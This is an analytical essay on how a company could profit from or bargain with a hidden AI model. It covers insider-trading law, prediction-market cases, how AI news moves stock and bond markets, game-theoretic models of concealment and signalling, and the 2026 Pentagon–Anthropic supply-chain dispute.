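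Competitors have tried for decades to work out the methods of Renaissance Technologies, an American trading firm, with limited success. According to Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), the firm's Medallion fund earned about 66% a year before fees between 1988 and 2018 and made more than $100 billion in trading profits. The firm has kept the fund to around $10 billion because its strategies do not work as well with more money. A trading firm with a hidden AI system might also become well known for its success while outsiders could only guess at the cause.

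### Who may trade on the secret

American law bans trading on secret information only when the trade breaches a duty to somebody. In *Chiarella v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a printer who had worked out the names of takeover targets from documents in the print shop and bought their shares, because he owed the sellers no duty. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the Court accepted a second kind of duty, owed to the source of the information. A lawyer who secretly trades on a client's plans deceives the client and the law firm, even if the sellers are strangers.

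It is illegal for an engineer to buy shares in their own AI company just before it announces a breakthrough, if the news is material. Much the same rule applies when the company trades in its own shares. It can usually stay silent about a model, but it cannot legally buy back shares from investors while withholding material information about that model.

A company has far more freedom to trade in other firms' shares than in its own, because the secret belongs to it. A company planning a takeover may generally buy some of the target's shares before announcing the bid. On the same principle, an AI developer that expects its new model to hurt an industry could probably bet against that industry. It would lose this freedom if a partner had shared the information in confidence, and it could not spread false statements to move the price. Courts have not tested the principle on a company with a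 secret AI model. European law is stricter, since it can bar anyone who knowingly holds inside information from using it to trade, even if they owe no duty to anyone. It is less clear how that rule would apply to a company's knowledge of its own invention.

Lawyers use the term "shadow trading" for using inside news about one firm to trade another firm's shares. Matthew Panuwat was an executive at Medivation, a drug company that Pfizer was about to buy. He used the news to bet on Incyte, another drug company, whose shares were likely to rise once investors saw what Pfizer would pay. A jury found him liable in April 2024, and the case is now on appeal. The court fined him $321,000 after the verdict, according to Law360's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Panuwat*. The law firm Patterson Belknap reports that this was three times the profit.

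The outcome may depend on a few words in Medivation's rules. Akin's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026) explains that the company barred staff from using its secrets to trade in "another publicly traded company", a phrase followed by a list that included competitors and partners. Panuwat argues that the list was complete and did not cover Incyte, which made different drugs for different cancers. At the appeal hearing on 11 June 2026, one judge thought the rule clearly favoured Panuwat, while another suggested that its drafters had known what they were doing. Akin thought even the sceptical judge's comments pointed to a new trial at most.

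The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading* notes that no federal appeals court has yet accepted the shadow theory. Even if the Ninth Circuit does, it would be unclear how the theory applies to AI companies. The trial court relied on Medivation and Incyte working in the same small part of the drug industry. A new AI model might affect software firms, chip makers, electricity suppliers and call centres at once, and a secret about the model probably would not count as inside information about every one of them. An AI company could avoid some of this uncertainty by banning its staff from using its secrets to trade in anything.

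### Staff who bet on AI companies

Prediction markets let people bet on almost any event, including the date on which a company will release a model. The best-known is Polymarket, where customers trade in cryptocurrency. In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee over such bets. According to an internal message quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, the employee had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". OpenAI did not name the employee or give details of the trades.

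Wired also found signs that the problem went beyond one person. Thirteen new accounts had bet a combined $309,486 on the right outcome shortly before OpenAI launched its web browser. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* cites a wider count of 77 suspicious positions across 60 accounts, on events such as the release dates of GPT-5 and the video model Sora. A suspicious position may belong to an insider, an insider's friend or an outsider who guessed correctly, so the count is at best a rough guide to the extent of insider trading.

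Prosecutors have gone furthest in a case against a Google software engineer, Michele Spagnuolo. In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that he risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket between October and December 2025 and made about $1.2 million. No court has ruled on the allegations. The bets concerned what people had been searching for on Google, not a hidden model. Fortune reports that the FBI traced the cryptocurrency payments, and that Google said the information came from a tool available to all its employees. Because Spagnuolo lives in Switzerland, Law360's *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach* expects the case to help settle how far American commodities law applies to trading abroad.

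These cases show that some people inside technology companies will trade on secrets even when the rules forbid it. They are weak evidence of how much a company could earn, because the markets are small and careful traders are less likely to appear in the record. The alleged Google profit is about a twenty-thousandth of $24 billion. The more serious problem for a company with a secret is that betting on it also reveals it. When thirteen new accounts suddenly bet on the same launch date, every other customer of the site can infer that something is about to happen.

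### What AI news has done to share prices

On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, which removed about $589 billion from its market value, the largest one-day loss any company had recorded. Investors were reacting to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose R1 model performed close to the best American ones. DeepSeek had built R1 on an earlier model and estimated that the final training run for that model cost about $5.6 million. Investors feared that AI would need far fewer chips than they had assumed.

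Someone who had shorted $1 billion of Nvidia shares the day before would have made about $170 million. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer. The American investor Bill Ackman publicly wondered whether the fund had placed such a bet, but nobody has produced evidence that it did.

The timing makes the fall hard to interpret. DeepSeek had released R1 a week earlier, on 20 January, and had published the cost figure in December, but the price moved only when investors started paying attention. A trader with perfect knowledge of the model could not have known which day that would be. The fall also does not show that the fear was justified. Nvidia's shares rose about 9% the next day, and in October 2025 it became the first company worth $5 trillion.

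Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's model with unusual hacking skills, is a closer example of undisclosed development because news of it first came from a leak, before the company had announced it. Investors then sold shares in cybersecurity companies.

| Date in 2026 | News | CrowdStrike | Palo Alto Networks | Zscaler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February | Next trading day after Anthropic unveils a limited preview of a tool that scans code for flaws | Nearly −10% | −3% | Nearly −10% |
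| 27 March | Fortune has reported the Mythos leak the day before | −5.4% | −5.5% | −5.6% |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and names its partners | +6.2% | Nearly +5% | No figure |
| 9 April | Two days after the announcement | −7.5% | −3.9% | −11.4% |

The February figures come from B2B News' *Cybersecurity stocks slump on AI fears* (2026) and the March ones from ShareCompare (2026), which recorded them while the market was still open. VPNCentral's *Cybersecurity stocks slide after report* cites Bloomberg's finding that a fund of cybersecurity shares lost 4.5% that day. Stocktwits' *CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Stocks Surge* reported the April rise, and CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* reported the fall two days later.

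CrowdStrike and Zscaler fell less after the leak than they had a month earlier, when Anthropic unveiled a fairly modest tool, but Palo Alto Networks fell more. This comparison doesn't show whether investors react less to a rumour about a hidden model than to an announced product. Investors may also have priced in much of the bad news in February. Other events also moved markets. Stocktwits notes that a ceasefire between the United States and Iran lifted shares on the night after the April announcement.

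News about the same model sent the same shares down, up and down again within two weeks. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks rose on 7 April because Anthropic had chosen them as partners, and investors briefly thought the model would help the two companies. Someone who knew everything about the model's abilities on 6 April, and therefore sold CrowdStrike short, would have lost 6% the next day. Anthropic also knew about the partnerships, but it might still have misjudged how investors would react. Professionals disagreed even after the shares had moved. PYMNTS's *Concerns About AI Model Capabilities Drive Down Cybersecurity Stocks* (2026) reports that two analysts thought the market had drawn the wrong conclusion in March, one of them because a greater threat would mean more work for security experts.

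These episodes show that news about a single model can change the value of other companies' shares by tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, but not how much of that its developer could make as profit. To make $1 billion from a 5% fall, a trader would need to sell $20 billion of shares short, and orders of that size would move the price long before the news came out.

### Interest rates as a signal of expected AI

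If investors expected AI to change the whole economy, the effects should appear even in assets with no direct connection to technology, such as government bonds. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argued in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that the prospect of either the best or the worst outcomes would raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in the future, or if they expect to be dead. When people save less, borrowers have to pay higher interest.

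A standard formula in economics gives a rough idea of the size:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly risk of extinction + (γ × growth rate)

γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1% and γ is 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%. Chow and colleagues define transformative AI, in the favourable case, as technology that raises world growth above 30% a year. If people were certain of such growth, the rate would be above 31%. With 2% growth and a 5% yearly risk of extinction, the rate would be 8%.

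Chow and colleagues first made the argument in an online post, when real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating it. They considered share prices a less reliable signal, because faster growth raises companies' future profits but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today. Their evidence from bonds and surveys supports a link between expected growth and real rates. But it comes from growth differences of a few percentage points, and nobody can check whether the link holds at 30% growth.

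*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how US government bond yields moved around AI model releases. The latest version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields, the annual return a bond offers at its current price, fell by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds and stayed lower for about six weeks. A fall of that size raises the price of a 20-year bond with no interim payments by about 2%. Yields should have risen if the releases had made investors expect faster growth.

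The researchers then sorted the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their predicted date for general AI earlier or later around the time of each release. The falls were concentrated in the 17 releases where the date moved earlier. In the other 13, the change was smaller and could easily have been due to chance.

Thirty events is a small sample, and many overlapped with one another and with other economic news. To see whether the result could be luck, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with randomly chosen dates. Within 15 trading days of a release, a result so extreme had about a 4% probability of occurring by chance, even after they allowed for having tested many kinds of bond. Over 30 trading days the probability was about 13%, too high to rule out luck.

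The falls usually began before the release, when outside testers and some early customers already had certain models. Information could have been leaking from the companies into the bond market, but investors could equally have expected the releases, or a few unrelated news events could have happened in the same weeks by chance. The study cannot show which explanation is right.

Economists also disagree about why yields would fall on good news for AI. On the simplest reading, each release made investors expect consumption to grow about 0.05 percentage points a year more slowly, or see a lower chance of some extreme outcome. Caleb Maresca has another explanation, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). AI could make the owners of capital rich while workers lose income, which would raise demand for safe bonds. In Maresca's model, the safe interest rate falls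 to nearly zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* discusses a third possibility, that AI would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer.

The type of release may matter too. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) extended the method to open models, whose weights anyone can download. There have been few open releases, but Andrews and Farboodi report that yields rose around them and fell around closed ones, possibly because investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely.

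Bond yields can reflect only what investors believe, so a system known to thirty people would leave them unchanged unless those people traded on a huge scale. The market for US government debt is so large that a hidden firm could bet heavily there without moving the price much, but theories disagree about whether it should buy or sell. Chow and colleagues' theory implies that a firm certain that transformative AI is imminent should sell long-term bonds, while Maresca's implies that it should, if anything, buy them.

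## How hidden capabilities change bargaining

A company could also use a hidden system to drive harder bargains with suppliers, rivals or governments. Most of the theory about secret strength in negotiations comes from research on war, where no court can enforce a deal.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight instead of negotiating a settlement. War destroys lives and resources on both sides, so two states that agreed on how a war would probably end could settle on similar terms without fighting and share what they saved.

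### Why talks can fail

Suppose that two sides, A and B, are dividing something worth 100, and that a conflict would cost each of them 10. If each has an even chance of winning everything, each expects 50 − 10 = 40 from conflict and will refuse anything less. Any split that gives A between 40 and 60 therefore settles the dispute. In general, if p is A's percentage chance of winning, the splits that both sides will accept are

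p − A's cost ≤ A's share ≤ p + B's cost

A more destructive conflict widens this range, which leaves more room for a deal. The example assumes the sides can divide the prize. Fearon thinks they usually can, because they can add money or other issues to the deal.

Now suppose A has a hidden AI system that raises its true chance of winning to 80%. A expects 70 from conflict and rejects anything lower. B still believes the odds are even, so it offers at most 60, and the talks fail. If B had known about the system, it would have expected only 10 from conflict and would have conceded up to 90. Any share for A between 70 and 90 would have suited both sides, but they fight and lose a combined 20.

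A careful opponent would wonder why A had turned down 60. Suppose B knows that A either has even odds or has a hidden system and 80% odds, and B can make one final offer. If B offers 40, an ordinary A accepts and B keeps 60, but an A with a hidden system fights and B expects only 10. If B offers 70, A accepts in either case and B keeps 30. If s is the chance that A has the system, the low offer is better for B when

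60(1 − s) + 10s > 30

This holds whenever s is below 60%. B could see a 50% chance of a hidden system, still offer 40, and end up in a conflict half the time. Talks can therefore fail even when B takes the possibility seriously.

Private information makes conflict possible but not certain. Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

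### Why an announcement may not be believed

A can't solve this problem just by telling B about the system. An A without the system would make the same claim, because B would raise its final offer from 40 to 70 if it believed the claim. B therefore learns nothing from the announcement. Fearon showed that in a simple bargaining model, statements that require no sacrifice from the speaker generally leave the risk of war unchanged.

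He found the same problem in the crisis that led to the First World War. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Germany's leaders knew that Russia had a reason to sound determined whether or not it would fight.

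A signal is convincing only if a weak side would lose more by sending it than it could gain by bluffing. Suppose A and B share the savings from peace equally once they agree on the odds, so that an ordinary A gets 50 and a strong A, which has the hidden system, gets 80. An ordinary A would give up as much as 30 to pass for a strong one. A strong A would give up only as much as 10 to prove itself, because it could fight and expect 70. A useful signal must therefore require an ordinary A to give up more than 30 and a strong A to give up less than 10.

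Spending money in public fails this test because it costs a company the same whether or not it has a powerful model. A computer-checked proof of a famous conjecture passes, since a company with the right model can produce one easily and a company without it probably can't, however much it spends. But the proof is only evidence of mathematical ability, so B might reasonably doubt that the same model could break into B's computers or win a price war.

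AI companies have an additional credibility problem because they profit from looking advanced. Ding (2026) notes in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* that OpenAI's chief executive called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing". The criticism came even though Anthropic had backed its claims with published test results.

### The choice between concealing and revealing

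Proving a hidden capability to an opponent can be a mistake, even if the proof is convincing, because it can make the capability less effective. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew more about its own recently reformed army. It repeatedly offered compromises, which Russia refused. Fearon points out that Japan could have reduced its chance of winning by explaining its plan to Russia.

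Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, use the term "clandestine capabilities" for assets that may stop working once an opponent learns about them. The owner can't use one to deter an attack while keeping it completely secret. If the owner merely claims to have it, the opponent will probably be sceptical, and if the owner demonstrates it, the opponent can work on a defence. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. After a spy ring told the Soviet Union, the Americans lost much of this ability and took years to regain part of it.

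In the bargaining example, the right choice depends on what B can do after a demonstration. A's true chance of winning starts at 80% in each row.

| A's hidden advantage | A's chance after B responds | A's share in a settlement |
|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack that B can block completely with software patches | 50% | 40 to 60 |
| A cyberattack that B can only partly block | 65% | 55 to 75 |
| A research lead that B cannot quickly match | 80% | 70 to 90 |

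In the first case, A loses its whole advantage by revealing it. A does better to keep the attack secret and fight, with an expected payoff of 70, even though the conflict wastes 20. In the last case, A can show B what it has and settle for at least 70 without a fight. Secrecy therefore endangers negotiations most when the hidden advantage is easy to counter.

A cyberattack that works only once can also give its owner a reason to use it early. Suppose two sides are dividing something worth 100, each would lose 10 by fighting, and whoever strikes first has a 65% chance of winning it all. Each side then expects 55 from a surprise attack, so no split can give both as much as they expect from attacking. This happens whenever the first attacker's chance of winning exceeds 60%. Fearon doubts that such an extreme case has caused many wars, but he thinks smaller first-strike advantages make other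 disputes harder to settle.

An AI model that finds software flaws lies between the first two rows of the table. The opponent can patch any flaws the owner reveals, but the model can look for others, so the owner could demonstrate a few and keep the rest secret. The opponent can also search its own software with a public model, which may find flaws almost as well even if it is worse at exploiting them. The owner of a hidden model would therefore have a temporary advantage, mainly against opponents who were slow to install patches.

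Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, found that a state is more likely to reveal a secret capability if it could replace the capability and if the adversary seems unlikely to develop an effective countermeasure. They wrote about long peacetime rivalries, in which a state can gain from impressing its opponents for years before any war. The rule fits a large research lead fairly well, because a competitor can't quickly copy years of experiments. It also suggests that a company should be more reluctant to reveal a unique method than one it can replace.

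The owner can sometimes reveal what a capability does without revealing how it works. Green and Long's earlier article describes how the United States apparently let the Soviet Union learn in the 1980s that stealth aircraft worked, while feeding it false information about how. A company can do something similar without deception by publishing a mathematical proof, which readers can check without learning how the company trained the model. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, agrees that a state can combine revealing and concealing. He adds that a completely secret weapon may perform badly because its users never practise with it under realistic conditions. Similarly, a company with a hidden AI system could turn down a good offer because it relied on an untested estimate that the system had an 80% chance of success.

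A rival can still react to a research lead it can't remove. Ding reports that OpenAI said it had begun a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. His own mathematical model describes a laboratory that finds a dangerous capability and must decide whether to warn others. Warning them helps defenders, but it also suggests to a rival that the laboratory may be ahead.

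In Ding's model, the rival speeds up only if it thinks a laboratory is likely enough to be ahead, and laboratories that are ahead stay silent more often because they have more to lose. Suppose that 60% of laboratories with such a finding are ahead, that the rival will speed up if it puts the chance at 50% or more, and that a faster rival harms an advanced laboratory by 2 units and an ordinary one by 1. If a warning brings the laboratory a benefit of 1 unit, before the cost of preparing it, the rival speeds up after a quarter of warnings. If the benefit rises to 2, there are twice as many warnings and the rival speeds up after half of them, so it speeds up four times as often overall. In both cases, the rival believes that a laboratory that issues a warning has a 50% chance of being ahead. Someone who tracked only the number and content of the warnings would not see that the rival was speeding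 up after a larger share of them. Ding acknowledges that public records can't show whether Anthropic's announcement in April changed OpenAI's plans.

### When a strong side pretends to be weak

In late November 1950, American commanders in Korea estimated that they faced no more than about 70,000 Chinese troops, but China had secretly moved in more than 300,000. General MacArthur launched an offensive on 24 November, and the Chinese army shattered it. China had seemed to want to stop the Americans from advancing at all, so Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, asks why it had not shown its strength earlier. He argues that a visible army might have deterred the Americans, but would have been exposed to their air power if deterrence had failed.

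The same reasoning applies to a hidden AI system whenever the other side can prepare for it. Suppose that B can take precautions at a cost of 6. They would cut A's chance of winning from 80% to 58% if A has the system, but only from 50% to 48% if it doesn't. If q is B's estimate of the chance that A has the system, precautions are worth their cost when

22q + 2(1 − q) > 6

So B prepares only if q is above 20%. If A makes a bold demand and B becomes suspicious, A expects 58 − 10 = 48 from conflict. If A asks for little and a conflict breaks out anyway, A expects 70. A strong A may therefore make the same modest demand as a weak A, even though it gets a worse deal if B agrees. Slantchev concludes that the lack of a costly signal is not clear evidence of weakness.

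The opposite can happen when a side can prove its strength without using up resources or helping its opponent prepare. The opponent then takes silence as a sign of weakness, much as investors in Grossman's and Milgrom's models take it as bad news. In a military example from *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026), an attacker that can't tell whether the defender is strong settles for a minor attack. Once an AI system can verifiably disclose the defender's strength, strong defenders disclose it and avoid attack, while any defender that stays silent suffers a major attack.

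Others could prepare for an AI company's hacking or negotiation tools if they knew about them, so the company has more reason to hide these tools than to hide mathematical proofs. Its silence about the tools is therefore weaker evidence that it has none than its silence about proofs would be that it has no proofs.

States also reveal secret capabilities when they need help in a crisis. CSIS's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a think-tank report on how China and Russia disclose new weapons, identifies three reasons: to avoid direct military action, to reduce the risks of brinkmanship and to compensate for weakness on the battlefield. The third reason has a commercial equivalent, since a company losing customers has more reason to show off an unreleased model than one whose products are selling well.

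### Attacking on suspicion

The analysis so far has assumed that the odds change only if B responds. An unfinished project creates another problem because one side expects to become stronger. Suppose that A and B are evenly matched today, but A's project will raise its chance of winning to 80%. B expects 40 from a conflict now but only 10 from one after A has finished, so A could then offer it as little as 10.

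A could promise to leave B 45 permanently, which both would prefer to fighting now. But once A was stronger, nobody could make it keep the promise. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, and it can cause war even when neither side has secrets. In his account, B attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it does not fear an invasion.

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) adds secrecy to this problem. When B can see A's investment clearly, the threat of a preventive attack deters A from starting, and peace holds. When A can hide the investment, it may be tempted to finish the project before B finds out. B knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence that a project exists.

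A numerical case shows how easily B could attack the wrong target. B initially thinks there is a 5% chance that A has a hidden project. A sensor detects 80% of real projects but also raises a false alarm in 10% of cases where there is none. If a project succeeds, B loses 50. An attack costs B 12 and, for simplicity, always stops the project. After an alarm,

chance of a project = (0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%

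If B waits, its expected loss is 30% of 50, or about 15. An attack costs only 12, so it looks worthwhile, though seven times in ten there is no project. In 1,000 such situations, the results would be:

| | A has a project | A has no project |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor raises an alarm | 40 | 95 |
| The sensor stays silent | 10 | 855 |

B would launch 135 attacks, 95 of them against projects that don't exist. Real projects are rare, so false alarms outnumber correct ones even when the false alarm rate is fairly low. The 2003 invasion of Iraq illustrates the risk of attacking on a false alarm. The United States and its allies invaded partly because they believed Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction, but searches afterwards found no stockpiles.

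If B added an independent sensor of the same quality and attacked only when both raised an alarm, it would attack about 9 or 10 innocent targets instead of 95. It would still catch 32 of the 50 real projects, and after two alarms its suspicion would be 77%. But a second check takes time, and B may not wait if it thinks the project is nearly finished. Mistakes also become more likely when a side loses less by attacking. If that loss were only 2, a side with no sensor would do better to attack on the initial 5% suspicion.

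The 5% can also change, because A considers its chance of being caught when deciding whether to start a project. Suppose that B attacks after every alarm and that success is worth 50 to A. A secret project is then worthwhile if A would lose less than about 14 from an attack. If the sensor detected 95% of projects, that threshold would fall to about 3. Good detection therefore deters some projects. False alarms weaken this effect, because A can be attacked even if it has no secret project.

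Researchers disagree about how often such reasoning leads to war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an online essay that applies Fearon's theory to AI, argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence, mainly because of commitment problems. *Peaceful Uncertainty* argues that standard models predict too much war because they assume that states know how power will shift. In its own model, states estimate the shift from past and present capabilities, and commitment problems cause war less often. Governments may also not take AI seriously enough to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that policymakers who lack concrete evidence will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That would lower B's initial suspicion to well below 5%, though a dramatic public result could raise it quickly.

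### When one side is a company

The logic of private information also applies quite well to companies. Fearon compares his account to research on lawsuits, which can go to trial because each side knows things about its own case that the other doesn't. For a company, the equivalent of fighting might be a trial, a price war, or buying from someone else.

In negotiations with suppliers, a company may want to look weaker or stronger, depending on what its hidden system does. Suppose a chip is worth $40,000 to an ordinary buyer but $70,000 to a company whose system makes unusually good use of it. A supplier that knew this could charge up to $70,000 instead of at most $40,000, so secrecy could save the company up to $3 billion on 100,000 chips. A company whose system could design chips would want the supplier to know, because buyers with a good alternative usually get a lower price. If the supplier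 thought this was a bluff, the talks could fail, as they did between A and B.

Merger talks between two AI companies are closer to Fearon's example. If their public models are equally good, an even split looks fair, but a company with a much better hidden model will refuse it. Companies can solve this problem more easily than states can. They could ask an outside evaluator, bound by confidentiality, to test the hidden model and report only how good it is. In American lawsuits, courts can order each side to hand over relevant documents. These methods work less well if a company fears that its rival will learn the technique behind its model, or if the evaluator sees only what the company chooses to show.

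A company negotiating with its own government faces an opponent that can change the rules. The company might reveal a hidden model to get a contract, more electricity or help with security. But if the government responded by forcing it to slow down or nationalising it, as executives may fear, the company could do little except go to court, lobby or threaten to stop cooperating.

A government that suspects a company of hiding a model can inspect the company instead of waiting or attacking. Suppose an inspection is as effective as an attack but costs 1 instead of 12. With a possible loss of 50, inspecting is worthwhile whenever suspicion is above 2%, so the government should inspect at 5% even without an alarm. Most inspections would find nothing, but a mistaken inspection would do far less harm than a mistaken attack, which could start a war. An innocent company would lose some time and perhaps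 some confidentiality.

Several assumptions behind the models of war fit companies badly:

- Fearon treats each state as a single decision-maker. A company's managers, shareholders and staff can want different things, and an employee can quit or talk to a reporter.
- States often can't replace the neighbour they are bargaining with, while a company can usually find another supplier or customer.
- A settlement between states avoids waste, but a settlement between rival companies can harm everyone else. A price war costs the sellers money and saves their customers money, and competition law often forbids the sellers to agree to end it.
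- A company can't lawfully sabotage a rival's data centre, although some strategists have proposed that governments deter rival AI projects with threats of sabotage. A worried company is more likely to cut prices, hire the rival's researchers or complain to a regulator.

The commitment problem is also usually smaller for companies, because courts can enforce their contracts. But legal enforcement works only while the penalty for breaking a contract is larger than the gain. Patell and Guest (2026) describe this difficulty for states in *Demonstrating Restraint*, where they note that powerful AI could make its owner so much stronger or richer that costs that look large today would later seem trivial. A $10 billion penalty would seriously threaten most companies, but it is only 0.5% of the value of a company worth $2 trillion. Patell and Guest also note that intentions can change, because new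 people take charge or the same people want different things once they have more power. Both problems apply to a company's promise about how it will use a future system.

Foreign governments may treat a company as an extension of its home state rather than as a private party. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo system had mastered the board game Go, as an extension of American state power. If a foreign government saw a company's hidden model the same way, it might respond as though the company's government had built it, even if that government did not know the model existed.

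## What a company's secret does to relations between states

A foreign government can mistake a company's secret AI model for a state project only if it has heard of the model. The effect of such a model on relations between states therefore depends largely on who knows about it.

### Who knows, and what they can do

| Who knows | What the company can do | What its home government can do | What rival states can do |
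|---|---|---|---|
| Only the company | Use the model as it likes, within the law and its supply of chips | Nothing aimed at this model | Act on general suspicion |
| The company and its home government | Trade access for contracts, electricity or protection | Test, protect, restrict or demand the model | Guess from indirect signs |
| The company, its home government and a foreign intelligence service | The same, usually without knowing about the leak | The same, while overestimating its lead | Steal the model, sabotage it or prepare defences |
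| Everyone but the public | Deal with officials in private | Negotiate with rival states | Negotiate, threaten or race |

If only the company knows about its model, its home government can't protect the model or bargain over it, but other states may still hold that government responsible for what the model does. In 2026, AI agents from American companies broke into outside organisations during security tests. If an undisclosed model had broken into a foreign ministry, the US government could truthfully have denied any involvement, but the foreign government would have had little reason to believe the denial.

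A foreign intelligence service that discovers a company's secret model will usually keep quiet, because a protest could expose its source. The company and its government then go on planning as if the model were still secret, as the Americans did while Soviet spies were reporting on the Manhattan Project. A foreign service could also learn of a model before the home government does, as the America First Policy Institute fears. The rival state could then prepare for a model that the home government could not guard because it did not know the model existed.

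Rival governments sometimes hide the same fact from their publics. In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson describes how Soviet pilots covertly fought American ones in the Korean War. The US government knew and said nothing, partly because public anger could have pushed both countries into a wider war. Governments that all knew about a hidden model might stay silent for similar reasons. Their silence could make negotiation easier, but voters and most legislators wouldn't know about any bargain and so couldn't object to it.

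### What a home government can compel

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Claude, and Anthropic insisted on exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In a public statement, Anthropic said that current models were too unreliable for such weapons and that such surveillance violated fundamental rights. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that officials threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or to invoke the Defense Production Act and use its software anyway.

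The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950, lets the president make companies put government orders first. Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the Act's wording is ambiguous and that its reach depends on what the government demands. The law firm Jones Walker distinguishes between making a company provide a product and making it remove the product's safety features, and says the Act's power to allocate goods has gone largely untested since the Korean War. An expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* said no government had used the Act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe.

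A hidden model would pose a more basic problem, because officials have to know roughly what to ask for. The Defense Production Act also lets the government demand information from industry, and President Biden relied on it for his 2023 reporting order. A president who only suspected that a company had a secret model could probably use the Act to ask about it.

The Pentagon did not carry out its threat to use the Act. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk. Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026), in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*, described this as apparently a step back from the earlier threat, though still extraordinary. The government had used the label against foreign companies such as Kaspersky and Huawei, but apparently never against an American one.

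The Pentagon based the label on two laws, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains, and the courts have treated them differently. The Commerce Department took a third measure against the company in June.

| Measure | Effect | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Designation under a defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic from work on national security systems | A judge in San Francisco struck it down on 27 August |
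| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | Barred Anthropic from military contracts | An appeals court in Washington upheld it on 25 September, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Barred foreign nationals from using either model | The government lifted them on 30 June |

In a San Francisco ruling, Judge Rita Lin found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). She blocked the government-wide ban and an order by Hegseth that military contractors stop all business with the company.

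The appeals court split two to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority rejected the retaliation claim and took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation. Anthropic replied that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably rehear the case, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* The second designation remains in force until the full court rules otherwise.

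Both sides had leverage. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. But it kept its two exceptions, and eight weeks after losing in the appeals court, it sold a record amount of shares. The Pentagon could stop buying Claude but did not get the unrestricted use it wanted.

Whitford (2026) reported in *US says model opacity, trust breakdown behind Anthropic risk designation* that the Pentagon's legal defense of the designation rested partly on how opaque and fast-moving AI development is. A company that hid a system from its government would strengthen that argument against itself.

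### The export controls of June 2026

The June controls showed how quickly a government can act against a model it knows about. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later the government barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone.

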